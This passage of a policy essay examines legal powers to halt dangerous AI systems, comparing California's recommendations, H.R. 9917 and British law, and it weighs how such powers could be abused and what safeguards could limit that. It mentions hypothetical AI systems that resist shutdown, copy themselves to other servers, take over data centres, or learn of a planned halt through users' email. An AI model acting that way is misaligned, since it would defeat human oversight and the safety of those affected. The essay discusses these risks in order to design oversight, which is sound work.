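On 18 September 2026, Newsom returned to the idea in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He directed a state agency to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The agency also had to consider a kill switch for the most advanced models, with independent organisations continually testing the switch, but the order did not require anyone to build one.

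A report proposes letting California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives the conditions for an order, and Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic news article, describes how companies would prepare for one.

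| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting two other officials | State officials, if the developer cannot or will not act |
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control |
| What stops | The model service, or some customers' access to it | Training, agents and access to the model, with cloud providers' help |
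| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Appeal | To the secretary, and to a federal appeals court | To a court, which could suspend the order |
| Drills | None required | Regular tests by independent bodies |
| Restart | No procedure | The state lifts the order once the imminent danger has passed |

California's version is better in most respects. It would let officials act before the harm occurs, but would require stronger evidence and the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The shorter reporting deadline also matters, because officials cannot halt a system they have not heard about. Even 24 hours is a long time compared with the hour a capable system might need to copy itself.

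The tests would check whether a model can resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. Their value depends on who pays the testers. Rif Saurous of the evaluation organisation METR told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The article suggests that the state could assign the auditors instead.

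Newsom announced on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation, which he wanted lawmakers to pass within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators were due back on 7 December. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has also said he intends to turn the recommendations into law.

A California law would probably be challenged in court. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. State and federal orders could also conflict in an emergency, for example if California halted a model that the US military was using.

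### Britain's existing powers

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed amendments on AI shutdown to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the government refused them.

The bill itself deals more directly with hardware than either American plan does. As introduced in November 2025, it would regulate data centres of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if they serve only their owner. It would also let a minister direct regulated organisations to act when a threat to their computer systems endangered national security. A minister could perhaps use this power against an AI system that had taken over a data centre. The power is less suited to a case where a paying customer's AI system is attacking someone else while the data centre itself works normally.

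Britain also has a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, ministers can make temporary regulations without waiting for Parliament. They can use these to restrict movement, take over property and protect energy supplies, so in principle they could require a data centre or a power plant to stop. Ministers must be satisfied that existing laws are too slow or too weak. Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI emergency would qualify.

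### Layers the proposals leave out

Neither American plan provides for cutting a data centre's electricity. A company could obey an order by cutting the power, but a utility or the owner of a neighbouring power plant would have no new duty to help. California would involve cloud providers, which helps when they control the servers, but according to its report, models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

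H.R. 9917 does not mention satellites either. An order under it could require an American company to stop its model everywhere, including in orbit, because the bill does not limit shutdowns by location. The company might argue that the law does not apply outside the United States, since the bill mentions activity abroad only when it authorises investigations. A bidirectional halt would therefore need further laws that bind the power supplier and the satellite operator and let each act on the same order.

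### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government used an export-control order to halt foreign use of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable. In response, Anthropic suspended access for everyone, including Americans.

This is probably because a company cannot easily separate foreign users from domestic ones. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, so checking a customer's location may not be enough. A company that does not know its customers' citizenship can comply immediately only by cutting everyone off.

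The order restricted who could use the models, unlike an emergency shutdown for loss of control. An export restriction of this kind does not stop a company from running a model internally, so a model that was already attacking other computers on its own could have continued. Still, the sponsors of H.R. 9917 cited the episode when they introduced their bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

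The episode shows how an order aimed at some users can remove a service from all of them. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, treats it as further evidence that everyone involved needs a more stable regulatory system. Foreign customers have another reason to worry, because they cannot vote out the government that cut them off. A hospital or bank abroad could sensibly keep a second supplier outside American control, even if that supplier's model was weaker.

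### The case for giving governments the power

Supporters of H.R. 9917 argue no law guarantees that AI companies can shut down their most powerful systems. In a statement published by Rep. Lieu's office, one supporter urges Congress to fix this before a crisis forces it to. Another argues that developers who can stop their agents will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets.

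The second argument seems weaker, since companies would not need a law to make them do something that wins customers. The first is more persuasive because a company loses revenue as soon as it halts its own model, while most of the harm from keeping it running may fall on other people. The company may also be unable to act, as in the Brown scenario. The Brown researchers found that present US law offers no way to cut the power fast enough, so a government without new legal authority would depend on the company's cooperation.

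Officials can already ground an unsafe type of aircraft or close a contaminated food factory over the owner's objections. But an aviation regulator can usually examine the aircraft and publish its reasons. In an AI emergency, officials might have to rely on evidence that only the company understands, or that they cannot publish without helping an attacker. This makes the power more necessary and harder to supervise.

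### What governments did with internet shutdowns

Internet shutdowns are the best evidence of how governments use a communications off-switch. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Governments often justify shutdowns as a response to violence, but have also imposed them during protests and elections. Iraq and Syria have repeatedly cut off the internet nationwide for a few hours at a time to stop pupils cheating in exams.

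India shows how long an emergency measure can last in a democracy with independent courts. In August 2019, the government cut off telephones and the internet in Jammu and Kashmir as it removed the region's autonomy. Five months later, the Supreme Court ruled that an indefinite internet shutdown was unlawful and that officials had to publish their orders. But the court left officials to review the restrictions themselves. High-speed mobile internet did not fully return until February 2021, 18 months after the shutdown began.

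Halting one company's AI model does less to silence the public than an internet shutdown, which often has that purpose, because people can still communicate and use other models. The risk of abuse is greater if a country comes to depend on a few AI services for news, translation or organising. A government could then order a halt just before an election and claim that the model was out of control, and few outsiders could check the claim in time.

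### Pressure on other countries

A country that hosts most of the computing could use a kill switch to threaten countries that depend on that computing. Existing sanctions show how this might happen without anyone touching equipment in another country.

In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. Two months later, European Union sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, led Microsoft, an American company, to suspend services to the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

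A layered kill switch would give a host country more options for coercion, since it could halt a particular foreign customer, a region or every satellite that served a continent. The threat alone might be enough, so the country could abuse the power without ever ordering a halt. Each misuse could make the switch less effective, because countries that fear coercion will want their own data centres, which a halt order from abroad will not reach in a genuine emergency.

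### Action against one company

A government could also use the power to punish a company it dislikes or to help that company's competitors. A 2026 dispute in the United States suggests that this concern is realistic. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In late February, the defence secretary moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. A federal judge in California blocked the action in March as probable retaliation, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

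Under H.R. 9917, even a brief halt could be expensive. A company that earned the illustrative $50 billion a year from one model would lose about $685 million of revenue in the five days that the secretary has to reconsider. Some customers would switch to competitors and stay with them, even if a court later found the order unlawful.

Clearer triggers for a halt would make selective enforcement easier to detect. If the law defined loss of control by observable acts, such as a system copying its own model without permission, a halted company could show that a rival's system had done the same and kept running. The comparison would require incident reports from both companies. H.R. 9917 would exempt non-public information in such reports from freedom of information laws, so a court or an inspector with access to the confidential reports would have to make the comparison.

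### One owner for every layer

A private company could misuse a kill switch too. SpaceX took over Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. The combined company controls the Grok models, the Colossus data centre, the planned Starmind satellites and the Starlink network. It could cut a customer off from any of these without asking a utility, a cloud provider or another satellite operator.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine during its counteroffensive in September 2022, and that Ukrainian troops lost communications as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Either way, Ukraine's army depended on a service that its owner could switch off.

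If one company owns the model, the data centre and the satellites, its executives could also refuse to shut down any of them. With separate owners, the authorities can seek help from the others if one refuses.

The proposals would do little about a private owner who halts other people's computing. They regulate what companies must be able to stop, but this problem needs rules on when a company may stop serving a customer. Contracts could require a company to give notice and a reason before it suspends an essential service. They could make an exception for emergencies, with an independent body reviewing each use of it afterwards. Large customers may be able to negotiate such terms, but small countries might not.

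### Testing the safeguards

The main difficulty is that safeguards against abuse usually take time, and a dangerous system may do harm within minutes. The example arrangement below allows a fast halt but requires more approval the longer the halt lasts. It builds on the one-hour emergency halt suggested for linked sites.

| How long the system stays off | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | One authorised official, or the operator |
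| Up to 3 days | Two of three institutions: the AI regulator, the emergency management agency and an independent inspector |
| Longer | A court, at least every 30 days |

#### Several keyholders

Requiring several signatures prevents abuse only if the people who sign can safely refuse. H.R. 9917 involves three senior officials, but the president can dismiss all of them, and two need only be consulted. The institutions in the table would need leaders who are appointed by different people and cannot be dismissed for refusing to sign.

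The requirement that two institutions approve a halt's second hour is the weak point in an emergency. If they cannot be reached at night and the halt lapses, the dangerous system starts again. If the halt continues without their approval, one official can keep a system off indefinitely by making sure they are unavailable. A single automatic extension of perhaps 12 hours would limit both problems. An operator should be able to start a halt but not veto one, since the power exists partly for cases where the operator refuses to shut the system down.

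#### Court review

Reviewing an order before it takes effect would often be too slow. An alternative is to review it soon afterwards, as American law does with emergency surveillance. The attorney general can authorise the surveillance immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days, and the surveillance has to stop if the judge refuses.

A halt could work the same way, with a shorter deadline. Under H.R. 9917, by contrast, the company has to challenge the order, which stands if nobody does. Making the government apply would ensure that a judge sees every order, including those against companies that are too small or too dependent on government contracts to sue.

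Court review could still cause delay after the system has stopped. California's plan would let a developer seek a temporary injunction, and a judge with little time might suspend the order before anyone had examined the logs. The system would then run again while experts were still arguing. A judge could reduce this risk by allowing only a restricted restart, for instance without internet access. The judge would need independent technical advisers, because both sides would have reasons to exaggerate.

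#### Expiry

An expiry date helps only if renewing the order is difficult. During ethnic violence in the Indian state of Manipur in 2023, officials cut off mobile internet with orders that lasted only a few days each, but kept renewing them for most of seven months. Britain's emergency law is stricter. Regulations lapse after 30 days, or within seven if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers can make new ones but must return to Parliament each time.

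If a switch latches, the system can stay off after the halt order legally expires, because an official could fail to sign the release. The law would have to set a deadline for the release and let a court issue it if the official did not. The release should not restart the system by itself, because the order's expiry does not show that the danger has passed. The operator should still have to show that the fault is gone before restarting the system.

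If a law requires computers to have renewable permission to run, an agency could halt them by not renewing it, which may leave no order to expire or appeal. American courts can compel an agency to act, but generally only when it has a clear legal duty to do so. Such a law should therefore require the agency to renew permission unless there is a valid halt order, and treat any unexplained refusal as an order that the owner can challenge.

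#### Public records

A public record lets people compare the stated reason for a halt with what happened. A duty to publish is not enough to guarantee such a record. In India, almost two years after the Supreme Court ruling, a parliamentary committee found that the responsible ministries kept no records of internet shutdowns. The signing equipment could ensure that a record exists by sending each order only after storing a copy with an independent archive. Storing the copy would take less than a second, but the equipment would need several archives so that one failed connection could not block a halt.

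Publishing the order immediately could be dangerous, because many AI agents read their users' email and an announcement to customers might warn the system that the authorities want to stop. H.R. 9917 requires companies to notify users as soon as practicable after an order. It would be safer to warn hospitals and other critical users through a channel that the AI system cannot read, and tell everyone else after the servers have stopped. The authorities could publish their full reasons within days, without details that would help an attacker defeat the switch.

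H.R. 9917 would require a report to Congress on every order but sets no deadline for it. California's plan would have the Office of Emergency Services investigate after each order. The office might have taken part in the decision it was reviewing, which would make its investigation less likely to reveal mistakes.

#### Compensation

Neither American plan is reported to include compensation, and existing law may not require it. In 1941, the US Army destroyed oil facilities in Manila to keep them from advancing Japanese forces. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that the government did not have to compensate the owners. Courts could also deny compensation to a company shut down to prevent a catastrophe.

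Compensation can make companies more willing to report problems. The British government pays farmers for livestock it slaughters to control foot-and-mouth disease, so they have less reason to hide an outbreak. However, paying an AI developer in full for halting its own dangerous system would remove a reason to build it safely. A better rule would compensate bystanders in every case, and the developer only if the order was unjustified.

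If an agency had to pay for the damage from a mistaken halt out of its own budget, it might wait for better evidence until it was too late, especially if halting a large system could cause the illustrative $10 billion of damage. Compensation should come from a separate public fund, perhaps one that large AI companies pay into. Officials should be personally liable if they invented an emergency, but not if they acted honestly on the evidence they had.

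#### International control

International control would protect countries that depend on foreign computing, but it is the slowest safeguard. If several governments had to approve a halt command, any country needed for the quorum could delay it. The United Nations Security Council has this problem because each of its five permanent members can veto a decision. If computers instead needed these governments' permission to keep running, such a country could halt other countries' computers by refusing permission.

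Countries would agree more easily to international inspection than to an international body that could order a halt. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites and report violations, but it cannot shut down a reactor. A similar body for AI could verify that each country's switch works and examine the evidence after a halt. It could not stop a government from abusing its own switch, but if it found that there had been no emergency, that would help the affected countries retaliate or seek compensation.

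Countries could agree in advance that, in an emergency that crosses borders, each will briefly halt the systems on its own territory when another sends a signed warning. Each government would then keep control of its own switch. A false warning could still cause disruption in several countries, so the first halt might last an hour and cover only the system named in the warning. An hour would be long enough to examine the warning, but perhaps not to find every copy of the system. Countries would also need to name one government to act for each satellite, because several could have a claim to do so.
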